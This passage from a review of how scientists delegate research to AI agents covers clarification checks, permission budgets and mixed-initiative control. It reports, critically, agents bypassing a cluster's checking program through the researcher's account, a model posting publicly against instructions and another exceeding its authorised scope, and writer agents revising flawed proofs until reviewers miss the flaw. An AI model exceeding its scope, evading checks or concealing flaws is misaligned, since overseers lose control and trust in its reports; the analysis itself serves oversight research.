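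Ho and colleagues tested a related check on scientific software, but theirs inspects the agent's output without consulting a person. When the agent tries to finish, a program checks that the simulation's input files are present and valid. If they aren't, the agent gets a list of the errors and has to continue. This check and a version the agent could run while drafting together raised the average similarity score on ten difficult GEOS tasks from 0.720 to 0.781. On 30 tasks in the fluid simulation program OpenFOAM, the check at the end added 0.168 to a score between 0 and 1, although the team ran each task only once.

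The check did not reduce errors from wrong values. On the easier GEOS tasks, a bad value was the main error in 12 runs without the check and 15 with it. A permeability from the wrong rock is still a valid number, so a check that only looks for missing values will not catch it. The check would also have to look at where each value came from.

The check also has to run automatically. In an earlier version of their system, Ho and colleagues gave the agent a tool for looking up notes on GEOS, but the agent never used it. The notes helped only once the team put them in the instructions.

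### Asking when interpretations disagree

A developer can also estimate the model's uncertainty and have the agent ask when it exceeds a threshold. The model generates several interpretations of the request, or several answers the user might give to a clarifying question, and the program measures how much they differ. The agent proceeds if nearly all of them agree and asks if they are spread over several incompatible options.

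Pu and colleagues cite one such method, IntentSim, by Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi. They say that clarifying 10% of ambiguous cases doubled the performance gain, but they don't give the baseline. Zhang and Choi tested IntentSim on question answering, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another, which are much shorter tasks than a research project.

This method can fail when the model has learned one standard choice, because all its interpretations may contain that choice. If ten interpretations all assume Re = 100, the model will look certain even if the engineer needs Re = 20. The threshold also has to depend on the stakes, as Dong and colleagues' guessing games showed.

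### Training with a charge for questions

Developers can train the model to ask questions instead of adding an external check. They train it on incomplete tasks with a simulated user and reward conversations that bring out the missing information. They also penalise each useless question to discourage the model from asking about everything.

Trinh and colleagues did this with Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model. During each practice task, the agent could send questions to the benchmark's automatic respondent. It gained 0.3 points for a question that found an unresolved gap and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also gained points equal to the share of gaps it had found. The training then made high-scoring behaviour more likely.

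In a task with five gaps, an agent that finds four of them and asks two useless questions earns:

4 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 4/5 = 1.8

An agent that finds the same four gaps with 50 questions scores 1.2 − 4.6 + 0.8 = −2.6, while one that never asks scores 0.

The charge is mild. A question that hits a new gap is worth 0.3 plus one fifth, or 0.5, so if q is the chance of a hit, asking pays when:

0.5q − 0.1(1 − q) > 0

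This is true when q is above about 17%. Such a reward suits a model that asks too little, but a laboratory with busy scientists would probably want a larger penalty for asking. The reward also gives no credit for solving the task, so it teaches the agent to find gaps but not to use the answers.

Trinh and colleagues trained the model on 120 tasks in each field and tested it on 30 others. The paper reports that recall, precision and the share of tasks solved all rose, but it shows the gains in a chart and doesn't state their size in the text. Training on database queries also improved the model's questions about software, and vice versa, which the researchers take as evidence that the model had learned a general skill.

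That may be right, but in both fields the same respondent answered the questions in training and in the test. Some of the improvement could come from learning to phrase questions that this respondent accepts. The test also had only 30 tasks, so one extra success adds 3.3 percentage points.

Neither field was scientific research, and the annotators had made sure that agents could get the missing information only by asking. An agent that sets up GEOS simulations has a library of examples to copy from, so it would also need to learn when a value from someone else's simulation is good enough.

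## Which decisions can be delegated, and on what terms?

A scientist who can't rely on an agent to ask for clarification can settle some matters before the run by delegating the task on clearly stated terms, which leave fewer gaps for the agent to notice.

### The terms of a delegation

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes delegation from simply dividing a job into parts, because whoever delegates also transfers authority and assigns responsibility for the outcome. Before work starts, the two sides should agree on roles, resource limits, how often the agent reports, and how to verify the result. The paper draws heavily on studies of human organisations, so its advice rests more on analogy than on experiments with agents.

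For a scientific agent, a usable delegation has six terms. Suppose the engineer with the cylinder asks an agent to run the simulation at Re = 100 on a university's computing cluster:

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Objective | Find how often the force on the cylinder oscillates at Re = 100 |
| Permitted actions | Submit the job, read its logs, fix software errors, resubmit |
| Budget | Two retries and 8 GPU-hours in total (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor reserved for one hour) |
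| Evidence required | Agreement with the published reference values, plus the logs of every attempt |
| Conditions for stopping | No retries left, not enough budget, or a fix that would change the physics |
| Who answers for the result | The engineer |

The evidence term can matter a great deal, as a case from *ASCEND* (Liu, Herath and Petersen, 2026) shows. ASCEND lets an agent run computing jobs on shared clusters for a single researcher. The agent had to speed up a published simulator of landslides and similar flows by spreading its work over several processors. The team required the faster version to export results that matched the serial version's bit for bit.

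The running time of one large simulation fell from about twelve hours to about two. The comparison also revealed small differences that at first looked like rounding noise. Because the rule allowed no differences, the agent had to trace them, and it found two errors in the original program. One of them erased parts of the advancing flow and changed its local height by up to 33 metres. If the researchers had asked only for similar-looking results, the errors might have gone unnoticed. The researchers supervised the work and didn't keep the agent's transcripts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the diagnosis was the agent's own.

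Tomašev and colleagues would allow delegation only with this kind of check. If nobody can verify a task's outcome precisely, they want the delegator to split the task until each part can be verified. That works for a solver, but they give open-ended research as an example of work that is hard to verify. In the fusion study, the expert had to judge whether a pattern was physics or noise, and it's hard to see how anyone could split that judgement into parts that can be checked automatically. If scientists followed the rule strictly, they could delegate most of the implementation but little of the interpretation.

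They also accept that a short, predictable task with little at stake doesn't need any of this, because writing and checking the terms would take more effort than the task is worth.

The last term in the table is easy to neglect because it doesn't affect what the agent does. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to a responsible person, from delegation, which gives the agent a permission for a limited period. The permission expires automatically, and the owner can withdraw it earlier if the agent misbehaves. Under such a scheme, an agent allowed to move a detector on Tuesday night couldn't move it a month later, but the owner would still have to answer for what it did on Tuesday.

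### Permission for an action in a particular setting

Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, argue that permission should be set for each action and its environment, not by a global autonomy score. For example, deleting a file from a temporary folder is harmless, but deleting one from the only archive of the raw measurements could end the project.

A rule that specifies the action and where it happens can allow the first deletion and require approval for the second, whereas a score of "level 3" would have to allow or forbid both.

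Yang and colleagues suggest letting agents run low-risk code automatically, within limits on computing and network access. Explicit authorisation may be necessary for sensitive data, scarce materials, messages to the outside world and physical instruments. When an agent requests it, the person should see the exact action, the expected outcome, the uncertainty, the alternatives, the risks and the conditions for stopping, because a polished summary could hide the detail that matters. (How well people judge such requests is another matter.)

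Permissions also have to change. Reliable work on one microscope is little evidence that an agent will be reliable on another, and Yang and colleagues want scientists to narrow an agent's authority when its errors change or it moves to unfamiliar conditions. Delegation therefore takes more work than choosing a level from a menu. No list of permissions will cover every action, so the scientist also needs a default for unlisted ones. A sensible default is to let the agent take those it can easily undo and require it to ask about the rest.

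People may have reasons other than risk to keep a decision. Lubars and Tan, cited by Zheng and colleagues, found that willingness to delegate depends on motivation, difficulty, risk and trust. A doctoral student may want to do an analysis that an agent could do safely, because learning to do it is part of the degree.

### Rerunning a failed simulation

Liu and colleagues propose a machine-readable contract for computing jobs, and the cylinder example borrows its budget. Each job reserves one graphics processor for up to two hours, which uses at most 2 GPU-hours. The agent may go ahead without asking if two conditions hold:

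GPU-hours already used + GPU-hours requested ≤ 8

retries already used < 2

The first attempt and two retries use at most 6 GPU-hours, so ordinary reruns fit easily. Other responses to a failure may not:

| What went wrong | What the agent wants to do | Total GPU-hours | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run: a faulty line in the script | Fix the line and rerun | 4 | Go ahead |
| First run: not enough memory | Rerun on four processors for two hours | 10 | Ask |
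| First run: the solver misses its error tolerance | Loosen the tolerance and rerun | 4 | Ask |
| Third run: another software error | Fix it and rerun | 8 | Ask |

The second request exceeds the budget, although the agent still has both retries. The fourth fits the budget exactly but exceeds the retry limit. Three failures in a row suggest that the agent has misunderstood the problem, and another 2 GPU-hours probably won't help.

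The third request would use few resources, but it would change what counts as a correct answer. Liu and colleagues say control should return to the researcher whenever a repair would alter the scientific intent. An agent must not make a job succeed by dropping calculations, loosening an error tolerance or leaving out failed outputs. They also want the checks kept outside the files the agent can edit.

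In the second case, a useful request would include three facts: the job ran out of memory, four processors would bring the total to 10 GPU-hours, and a coarser mesh would stay within the limit but reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues point out that adding processors doesn't automatically combine their memory, so the engineer should also ask whether the program can use four processors.

For the first kind of failure, asking a scientist to approve the repair would waste time. In one recorded test, the team planted a fault that put some of the data on the wrong processor, and the job crashed after nearly three minutes. The corrected job, with one changed line, started 29 seconds after the crash.

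The full contract doesn't exist in software yet. The current checking program compares each request with a limit but doesn't keep a running total, so it can't enforce a total budget. In a test with a limit of 8 node-hours (a node is one computer in the cluster), it held a request for 10 until a person could approve it. But three separate requests for 6 node-hours would each be under the limit, and together they would use 18.

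### Who decided what in five projects

In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) delegated a complete computational study to an agent in stages. The agent had to reproduce a published analysis of quantum entanglement in Higgs boson decays. The analysis relies on Monte Carlo simulation, which uses random numbers to imitate many particle collisions.

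At first, the agent could only read the paper and the local files, reconstruct what the analysis required, and record anything unclear. Its instructions were not to fill gaps silently and to stop before running any simulation. The researchers then gave it permission to implement the theory, run small tests and finally carry out large production runs. They kept the authority to approve production runs, major configuration changes and changes to definitions they had frozen, and they chose which claims to publish.

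The agent's central values were within about 2% of the four published ones. The researchers then gave it an open question about whether the detector distorts the measurement. The agent proposed explanations and wrote the tests, and the researchers judged whether the tests made physical sense. The study traced the largest single part of the distortion to a rule that discards muons (heavy relatives of electrons) with too much activity around them. The researchers didn't record how much time they spent, so the study can't show whether delegation saved them any.

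In the second project, one scientist directed a team of agents at a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays, to map how tiny rods and particles arrange themselves in thin films. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) reports three sessions totalling more than 50 active hours. The scientist set the goals and changed them as results came in. A lead agent passed these goals to specialist agents that operated the instrument, analysed the images and used a statistical model to choose the next measurement.

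Two better-known systems, Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Co-Scientist generates and compares hypotheses for a scientist's research goal, and Luthra and colleagues note that later work has extended it towards laboratory procedures and machine instructions. People choose the disease that Robin investigates, and people carried out the laboratory work for its study of vision loss. AutoDNA automates the most laboratory work. Non-experts can make requests in ordinary language, and for its most complex task, storing data in DNA, it coordinates more than 20 instruments through over 9,300 hardware steps.

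| | Question | Method | Physical or computing work | Final claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | Scientist | Agents propose hypotheses and tests; scientists choose which to pursue | People run the experiments | Scientists |
| Robin | People choose the disease | Agents propose treatments and experiments, and analyse the data | People run the experiments | Researchers |
| Particle physics | Researchers | Agent proposes and implements; researchers freeze the definitions | Agent, with approval for production runs | Researchers |
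| X-ray experiments | Scientist | Scientist and agents | Agents operate the instrument | Researchers |
| AutoDNA | User | Agents plan the procedure | Agents and laboratory machines | Researchers |

In all five projects, people chose the question and were accountable for the claim. The two middle columns vary a lot. Robin made many of the intellectual decisions but operated no equipment, while AutoDNA controls a lot of equipment but starts from someone else's request.

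The agreement about final claims is weaker evidence than it seems, because journals generally don't accept AI systems as authors, so people must answer for any published project, however little they did. The first column also doesn't show how much the agents' freedom varied. Naming a disease leaves an agent much more freedom than asking it to find the brightest spot on a film.

Making people responsible for a claim doesn't guarantee that it is right. In 2023, the team behind the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making new materials, reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of them within days. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, a correction followed after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. The paper already had human authors. It helped that outsiders examined the work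 and that a named team was there to correct it.

### An audit of the X-ray experiments

Luthra and colleagues tried to measure how often the people and the agents relied on each other, which a table of roles can't show. They used the complete record of messages between the scientist and the agents and among the agents.

Language models first labelled each message by its purpose, without seeing who had sent it. In two further passes, they read the messages likely to matter and listed every idea, decision, finding and correction in them. If only one pass had found an item, at least two of three model checkers had to confirm it. The audit then linked these items. For a correction, it identified who had introduced the error, who had noticed it and who had fixed it, and it accepted a link only if two of three checkers agreed.

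The ranges below cover the three sessions:

| | Scientist | Lead agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all text written | under 1% | 74–86% |
| Share of ideas proposed | 20–21% | 49–57% |
| Share of decisions about ideas | 31–38% | 53–58% |
| Share of decisions about somebody else's idea | 51–55% | 35–44% |
| Own ideas that led to a change in the code | 48–61% | 36–45% |

The scientist wrote very little but made about half of the decisions in which one participant judged another's idea. The lead agent made more decisions overall, largely because it approved many of its own ideas. Counting words or total decisions would therefore underestimate the scientist's authority.

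Between 59% and 68% of error corrections involved more than one participant in introducing, noticing or fixing the error. The other participant was often another agent. The scientist caught somebody else's error in 18% of corrections in the first session, 8% in the second and 18% in the third. One participant introduced, noticed and fixed the error alone in only 7% to 13% of corrections.

One case shows why a second participant helps. The scientist wanted measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. But the scientist saw on a plot of the results that the points were still on a 0.05 mm grid. The setting was correct, but the code wasn't applying it until a specialist agent repaired it. The scientist also made errors, and the lead agent caught one of them, a value that was wrong by a factor of ten.

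A delegation should therefore give the agent permission to object. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents may be reluctant to challenge a request, much as junior staff hesitate to contradict a senior doctor. An agent that accepted the scientist's number would have followed its instructions but damaged the experiment.

The audit has several weaknesses. A Claude model performed it, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Code, so the auditor could miss the same things the agents miss. Two OpenAI models confirmed 79% to 94% of the chains of events, and a human annotator confirmed 62% to 86% of a smaller sample. When Luthra and colleagues counted only the chains that both OpenAI models accepted, the share of corrections involving several participants barely changed, at 58% to 70%.

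More seriously, the audit can count only errors that somebody noticed, and it weights a misread file name the same as a faulty measurement. The results also come from one scientist at one instrument. They show that the work was shared, but not what would have happened to the errors without the scientist.

### Scarce samples and steps that can't be undone

Agents at a synchrotron usually share one instrument and one sample, as Luthra and colleagues explain. Instrument time is scarce, and a measurement can permanently alter the sample, so the agents can't return to an earlier state and try another approach, as they could with an analysis on a computer. They can still analyse data and write reports in parallel, but they have to take turns with the instrument.

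Tomašev and colleagues want stricter control over irreversible actions. Some physical work can still be delegated. Letting an agent choose where to measure a film may be quite safe if the film survives the X-rays. If each measurement burns a small spot, a mistake in the same choices would do more lasting damage, so the scientist could reserve one corner for later checks and let the agent use the rest freely.

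The retry rule from the simulation doesn't carry over well either. When a computing job fails, the log often shows why, and a rerun uses only time. A failed experiment is harder to diagnose because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the fault may lie in the theory, the handling, the instrument, the material or the analysis. In biology, *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, lists silent failures, contamination and sample mix-ups among the hazards. An agent that automatically repeats an experiment with a contaminated reagent uses up more of the sample and gets the same wrong result, which may look like confirmation. Requiring a control measurement before any retry would be wiser.

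A scientist couldn't sensibly approve 9,300 hardware steps one at a time. They could instead approve the procedure as a whole, set limits on quantities such as temperature and volume, and require the system to stop before the few steps that consume the sample or can't be repeated.

In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) give similar advice for the instruments at their large X-ray facility near Chicago. They recommend software that can require an operator's approval before an agent changes an instrument's state or does anything irreversible. They also recommend that busy instruments reject new commands and that operators be able to take over immediately.

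### Written limits and enforced limits

A written limit works only if the agent keeps to it. In the particle-physics study, the researchers told the agent not to use the published results as a target, but nothing prevented it from looking them up. They acknowledge this and don't claim the test was blind. The 2% agreement is therefore good evidence of a successful reproduction only if the agent followed its instructions.

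ASCEND has the same gap in practice. Its checking program rejected 29 of 30 deliberately forbidden requests and held the remaining one for approval. But the agent can also bypass that program by sending jobs straight to the cluster through the researcher's account, as it did in all four of the team's recorded cases. In those cases, only the agent's instructions and the supervising researcher kept it within the site's rules.

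Agents often follow clear instructions. In a small comparison by Liu and colleagues, an ordinary coding agent that had read the cluster's rules prepared ten job requests, and all were acceptable, the same result as for the agent using ASCEND's interface. But the comparison covered only five tasks, each done twice, and a correct request was also the easiest way to finish the task. It is therefore weak evidence of how an agent behaves when following a rule conflicts with achieving its goal.

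In July 2026, OpenAI described a model built for long tasks that had posted material publicly against its instructions. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Neither case involved a laboratory, but a research agent also works for long periods and has many opportunities to exceed its authority.

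The safer approach is to make the agent unable to break the most important limits. Du, Yin and colleagues say that facilities should build physical safety limits into the control software or the agent's tools, rather than rely on the agent to enforce them. They say the software or tools should accept only approved kinds of command, and only at a limited rate. The cylinder agent could likewise have a cluster account with only 8 GPU-hours, and an agent that shouldn't publish anything needn't be given a website password.

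Permission records should also be kept outside the agent. An agent may rely on an approval that covered a different action, or report that it finished a step that failed. Du, Yin and colleagues therefore want the facility's software to check its own record of authorisations and completed commands, regardless of what the agent reports.

ASCEND's checking program also refused three of 14 legitimate requests because it searched for forbidden words regardless of context. One of the refused files was a set of notes on what users should not do. If such refusals are common, scientists may switch the checks off or bypass them.

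Software also can't easily detect scientific shortcuts. It can count GPU-hours, but it may not detect that a new error tolerance makes the result meaningless, or that the agent adjusted a setting until the answer matched a published one. To guard against such shortcuts, the researchers can keep the target values off the agent's computer, store the tests where the agent can't edit them, and save a complete log. The physicists did part of this by fixing their definitions and random seeds before the final comparison, so anyone could later check whether the agent had changed them.

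## How can control pass between scientist and agent during a run?

A scientist can't settle every decision when delegating work to an agent, because some only come up once there are results. Under mixed-initiative control, the scientist can then change the plan, take over a step or go back to an earlier result, and the agent can hand back a step it can't complete.

### A plan that both can edit

Suppose a sports scientist wants to know how much caffeine improves endurance runners' times. The agent proposes five steps: search for trials, choose which to include, copy each trial's result into a table, calculate the average improvement, and explain it.

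*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, CHI 2026) describes a document editor in which the researcher and the agent work on such a plan together. The researcher highlights a question in their notes, the agent suggests several plans, and the researcher picks one. They can then reword, add or delete steps, and use a switch beside each step to assign it to themselves or the agent. If an edit makes the later steps pointless, the agent replaces them. *MathCoPilot* (2026) describes a similar design in which a mathematician edits the outline of a proof and chooses which claims the agent should prove.

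The sports scientist might keep the second and fifth steps, which need the most judgement, and leave the rest to the agent. If the scientist runs the whole plan at once, the agent works until it reaches one of the scientist's steps, then waits. The scientist can also run one step at a time, or press a button that pauses the agent after the current step.

The scientist can open any finished step and correct its output, for example by deleting an irrelevant paper or adding one that the search missed. If the agent fails at a step, it alerts the scientist, who can either do the step themselves or tell the agent to try again. Cocoa's agent searches and summarises papers but can't run code, so the scientist would have to calculate the average elsewhere.

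### What to recompute after a change

Suppose the scientist includes 24 trials, which show an average improvement of 3%. The scientist reads the finished table and notices that in nine trials the runners knew whether they had taken caffeine. Those runners may have tried harder because they expected to be faster, so the scientist goes back to step 2 and excludes the nine trials.

| Step | Done by | After the change |
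|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for trials | Agent | Keep |
| 2. Choose which to include | Scientist | Redo, leaving 15 trials |
| 3. Copy the results into a table | Agent | Keep the rows for those 15 |
| 4. Calculate the average | Agent | Redo |
| 5. Explain the result | Scientist | Redo |

If the nine excluded trials averaged 5%, the new average is:

(24 × 3 − 9 × 5) ÷ 15 = 1.8%

Any explanation that still mentions 3% is now wrong. If the scientist had instead changed step 2 to include cyclists, the agent would also have to repeat step 1, because it had searched only for runners.

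In Cocoa, when the researcher reruns an edited step, the agent reruns everything after it, and nobody can run steps out of order. This prevents an old average from being kept alongside a new selection of trials. But the agent would also copy 15 sets of results a second time, and the scientist would presumably have to check them again. One participant in Cocoa's laboratory study ran steps one at a time partly because correcting an early step at the end would mean running all the later ones twice.

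### What researchers wanted to keep for themselves

Before building Cocoa, Feng and colleagues held hour-long sessions with nine PhD students. Each student brought a document from one of their projects, talked through how they planned their work in it, and tried a mock-up of an AI assistant. The documents contained meeting notes, to-do lists and open questions. An agent would need this context to understand the project, so the team put the agent inside the document.

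All nine students wanted help with finding and understanding papers but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning and synthesis themselves. One said that ideas came from reading and tinkering, so the process was as useful as the result. Another worried that the work would no longer feel like their own if an AI system made the important decisions.

Nine students recruited through one organisation and the team's contacts can't tell us how common these preferences are.

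### Cocoa against a chat window

The laboratory study had 16 participants, all doctoral or postdoctoral researchers in computer science or related fields. Each worked on two open questions from their own projects, spending about 25 minutes with Cocoa and about 25 minutes with an ordinary chat window. Both interfaces had the same agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the same literature search tools and document editor. Differences in the results should therefore come mainly from how people controlled the agent.

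| | Chat | Cocoa | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to steer (median rating out of 5) | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Easy to use (median rating out of 5) | 4.5 | 4 | No |
| Useful (median rating out of 5) | 3.5 | 3.5 | No |
| Time spent inspecting results | 54.1% | 33.6% | Yes |
| Time spent correcting results | 3.1% | 15.2% | Yes |
| Time spent planning | 17.4% | 21.5% | No |

(For Cocoa, the time spent correcting results also includes steps that participants did themselves.)

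No participant rated Cocoa as harder to steer than the chat window. Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps in their plans, and deleted about two of the 13 papers, topics or other items that a typical step produced. One participant explained that when something went wrong in Cocoa, they could return to a step and have the agent do it differently, whereas a chat has no steps to go back to.

Feng and colleagues conclude that Cocoa made the agent easier to steer without making it harder to use. The claim about steering is well supported. The claim about ease of use is less certain, because a study of 16 people could easily miss a moderate difference, and the chat window's median for ease of use was half a point higher. Participants also didn't find the results more useful, despite having more control over them. The study didn't measure the accuracy of the answers or the total time the work took.

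The Cocoa study also can't show which feature made the difference. An editable plan might have been enough without the option to stop after each step. The researchers suggest testing versions of Cocoa with some features removed.

### A week of ordinary work

In the lab, most participants gave every step to the agent, even steps that Cocoa had assigned to the participants by default. Some were curious what the agent would do, and one said there wasn't enough time to do steps themselves.

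Seven of the 16 then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects, and they kept more of the steps for themselves, including making strategic decisions, developing arguments, running experiments, reading closely, and working out what was new about an idea. One participant often kept the last step because it concerned the project's main innovation, and they didn't trust the agent with something nobody had tried before. Another had the agent find the key literature, added insights from their own interviews, and then had the agent propose interventions based on both.

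All seven participants found Cocoa helpful for finding and synthesising papers. One estimated that summarising 20 papers took about a minute instead of a day, though nobody checked whether the summaries were equally good. Several wanted to see which of their notes the agent had used. Some regretted that Cocoa, when revising a plan, discarded old steps whose results were still useful.

The week-long study had no comparison system, and its seven participants were volunteers who already knew the software. It is good evidence that people divide the work differently once they know an agent and have time, but it doesn't show that their research improved.

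### Pausing the agent while it works

Users can pause the research agent in *ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) at any moment, whereas Cocoa pauses at the end of a step. One language model, the planner, turns the user's request into a checklist and saves it as a text file. Another, the executor, carries out the first unfinished item with tools such as web search and a command line. The planner then reads the result and updates the checklist. The user can edit the checklist too, because it is an ordinary file.

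A message layer connects the two models to a web page, where the user sees each action, tool call and changed file as it happens. The layer also carries the user's actions back. When the user edits a file, the new version replaces the old one in the agent's workspace, and the executor receives a notice. When the user presses pause, all calls to the language models stop until the user resumes the run.

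ResearStudio displays each script before running it, so in the caffeine study, the scientist could pause the agent before it calculated the average, correct a line of code that counted one trial twice, and let it continue. But stopping calls to a model doesn't necessarily stop a program that the model has already started. On a shared computing cluster, the scientist might also have to cancel the job.

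Yang and Weng tested ResearStudio on GAIA, a set of questions that take several steps and tools to answer. It answered 74.09% correctly on the test set and 70.91% on the validation set, where the next best agent in their table scored 69.70% and OpenAI's Deep Research scored 67.36%. In another version of the paper, the results table lists ResearStudio's validation score as 69.70%, which would tie it with the next best agent, but the text still says 70.91%.

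Nobody intervened in any of these runs. The scores show that an agent can have an editable plan and a pause button and still perform well by itself, so developers needn't assume that such controls will lower its autonomous performance. Even this comparison is loose, because the other agents differed in more than their controls. The runs didn't test whether intervention helps, yet Yang and Weng claim that "collaboration enhances, rather than sacrifices, capability". In their discussion of limitations, they acknowledge that they haven't measured the practical benefit of human involvement. They also warn that constant monitoring can be mentally demanding and that users need enough expertise to spot subtle errors.

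### Returning to an earlier state

Sometimes the scientist wants to undo several steps, not just correct one. ResearStudio records successive changes to files, so the user can restore an earlier version or start a second branch from it to try an alternative. The sports scientist could keep one branch with all 24 trials and another with 15.

A written summary of the earlier work isn't enough for an agent to continue from an earlier point. *ScienceFlow* (2026) points out that text can't faithfully restore the working files and programs the agent needs. For example, a note that the agent "averaged 24 trials" doesn't restore the table or the script that produced the average.

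The agent also needs a record of why the scientist changed course. *MatHarness* (2026) describes a materials research agent whose project record contains the current plan, failed experiments, rejected claims and human interventions, and links decisions to the evidence for them. Without such a record, an agent that restored the 24-trial version could repeat the original mistake, because nothing in the older files would explain what was wrong with the nine trials.

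### Two fixed gates

Other systems give people control only at set points. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) presents agents for economic research that inspect a dataset, propose questions, run the statistics, write a paper and review it. A researcher chooses the question at the start and decides at the end whether to publish.

At the first gate, the researcher chooses among mostly feasible questions, because the agents inspect the data before proposing any. Of the 79 questions they proposed after inspecting the data, 69 were feasible, compared with 34 of 82 when the model knew only the dataset's name and the general topic.

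Twelve of 14 runs produced a finished paper without any other human decision. The remaining two stopped between the gates because a statistical model failed on sparse data, and a researcher had to change which data to include. These problems were at least easy to notice, since the runs stopped.

A questionable design doesn't stop a run. In one example, the researcher chose a question about how education affects the jobs of rural women in China. The agent then picked a statistical model that compares each person with themselves at different times. Most adults have finished their education, so this comparison reveals little about the effect of education. An economist might have objected before the agent ran the analysis, but there was no gate at that point. The automated reviewer raised doubts about the design, and its score for it rose from 3.2 to 5.8 out of 10 over three revisions. But the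 reviewer used the same language model as the agent that wrote the paper, so the higher score is weak evidence that the problem was solved.

A late gate does less harm in HLER than it would in a laboratory. A run takes 20 to 25 minutes and costs about a dollar in model calls, so the researcher can discard a bad paper and start again. Zhu and Wang warn that cheap runs make it tempting to try many questions and report only the one with a significant result. HLER logs every question it proposes, which makes selective reporting easier to detect but doesn't prevent it.

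### Interrupting through the agent's memory

FreePhDLabor lets the researcher choose when to step in. A manager agent passes work to other agents that develop ideas, run experiments and write papers. If the researcher sends a signal during the run, the agent finishes its current step, pauses, asks for instructions and stores them in its memory.

With FreePhDLabor, the sports scientist could interrupt the search and tell the agent to exclude any trial in which runners knew what they had taken. The agent would still apply that instruction to trials it found an hour later. HLER has no equivalent between its two gates. FreePhDLabor also saves the agents' memories and files, so the scientist could close the program and continue from the same point another day.

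Under this arrangement, an interruption has to wait until the current step ends, even if that step is a long experiment. When the agent's memory reaches 75% of what the model can read at once, the program replaces most of it with a summary and keeps only the last three steps in full. An early correction could then be reduced to a few words or lost, so it would be safer to save important restrictions in a file as well.

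The more basic difficulty is that the researcher has to know when to interrupt. The FreePhDLabor paper suggests giving the system a rough idea in the evening and waking up to a finished manuscript, but the researcher can't interrupt the run while asleep.

### Google's AI co-mathematician

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system released to a small number of mathematicians. A coordinator agent first discusses the problem with the mathematician and writes down a research question and goals. Work begins only after the mathematician approves them. Several groups of agents then pursue the goals in parallel, and the mathematician can message the coordinator at any time without stopping them.

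The agents can also ask the mathematician for help, and fixed rules make it harder for them to hide that they are stuck. For example, an agent that writes code can't mark it as finished until the tests pass and a reviewer agent accepts it. If the reviewer keeps rejecting the code, the work can't proceed, and the coordinator tells the mathematician. This seems better than relying on agents to decide when to ask, given how rarely they asked in the experiments on AstaBench and GEOS.

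The system keeps failed attempts, which helped the mathematician Marc Lackenby. He asked it about an open problem in group theory, whether every finite group has a finite description in which removing any one rule would make the group infinite. One set of agents tried to prove this and another tried to disprove it. The first result was a proof that the system had marked as incorrect because a reviewer agent found a gap.

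Lackenby read the failed proof anyway, thought the strategy was clever, and realised he knew how to fill the gap. The agents wrote up the corrected proof, and he made it more general and added examples. He uploaded his version for another review, which found two minor issues. If the system had deleted the failed proof, or if he had known less about the field, the attempt would probably have ended there. The paper presents this as one of several successes and reports that other users found the system less effective, so we can't tell how often such exchanges work.

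The rules for asking can also fail. Writing and reviewing agents sometimes disagree endlessly, and their reasoning gets worse with each round. In rarer cases, the writer revises a flawed argument until the reviewer can no longer find the flaw, so the mathematician gets no alert. Zheng and colleagues also find that current models are much worse than people at deciding how to respond to unexpected difficulties, which makes it hard to let the agents work for hours while the user stays in control.

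The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, a record at the time. As with ResearStudio, this result doesn't measure the value of human help, because the test used a special mode that skipped the opening conversation and accepted no human input after the initial question. The underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19%. Zheng and colleagues credit the gain to parallel attempts, reviews and tools, but the system probably also used more computing power than earlier entrants.

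### Stopping on a schedule or when something looks wrong

With fixed gates, the scientist knows when the agent will need their input and can do other work in between. The gates also leave a clear record of what the scientist approved. Free interruption lets the scientist deal with a problem as soon as it appears, provided somebody is watching the run.

Suppose a run takes 12 hours, each review takes 10 minutes, and an error is equally likely to occur at any time. If the agent stops every g hours, including at the end, then:

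reviewing time = (12 ÷ g) × 10 minutes

average delay before a review = g ÷ 2 hours

If a 12-hour run stops every four hours, the scientist spends half an hour in total on reviews, and an error goes unnoticed for two hours on average. Stopping every hour raises the review time to two hours and cuts the average delay to 30 minutes. Watching the whole run could remove the delay but would take all 12 hours. These figures apply only if the scientist is available at every stop and always spots the error. If the agent reaches a stop at midnight, it may do nothing until morning.

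A gate can also come too early for the scientist to notice a problem. In the caffeine study, a gate after step 2 might show only the titles and abstracts of the 24 trials, and the scientist may not be able to tell from these whether the runners knew what they had taken. The problem appears in step 3, when the agent reads the full papers. A gate at the end would reveal it too, but only after the agent had calculated an average from the wrong trials.

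Some systems stop when they detect a particular kind of problem. *TinyScientist* (Yu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent that pauses for human input if its code fails to run or departs from the experimental plan. Between stages, it also puts its main results in tables that the researcher can edit. Stops like these take little of the scientist's time when all goes well, and nobody has to watch the run. But they work only if the program can detect the problem. The code that averages all 24 trials would run without error and follow the plan, so it would not trigger a stop. To catch that mistake before the calculation, the scientist needs a gate after step 3 and a column in the table that records whether the runners knew what they had taken.

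## How should work and questions be scheduled when several agents share one scientist?

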